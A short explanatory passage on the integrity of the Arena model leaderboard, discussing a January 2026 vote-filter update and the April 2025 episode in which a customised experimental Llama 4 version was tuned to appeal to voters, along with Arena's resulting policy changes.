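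Arena's January 2026 update applied its vote filters more consistently and produced only small changes. This is weak evidence against large, crude campaigns, because if the filters had previously missed many false votes that they could catch, the update should have moved some models noticeably. The small changes do not rule out a campaign whose votes looked plausible, or one aimed at a leaderboard with few votes, where Arena warned of larger changes in scores.

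The clearest known case of gaming involved the model rather than the votes. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 appeared on Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the publicly available version to the site and changed its policies. Filtering voters would not have helped, because all the votes could have been honest.

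Arena's current rules require a developer that wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the tested one. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the public version differs.
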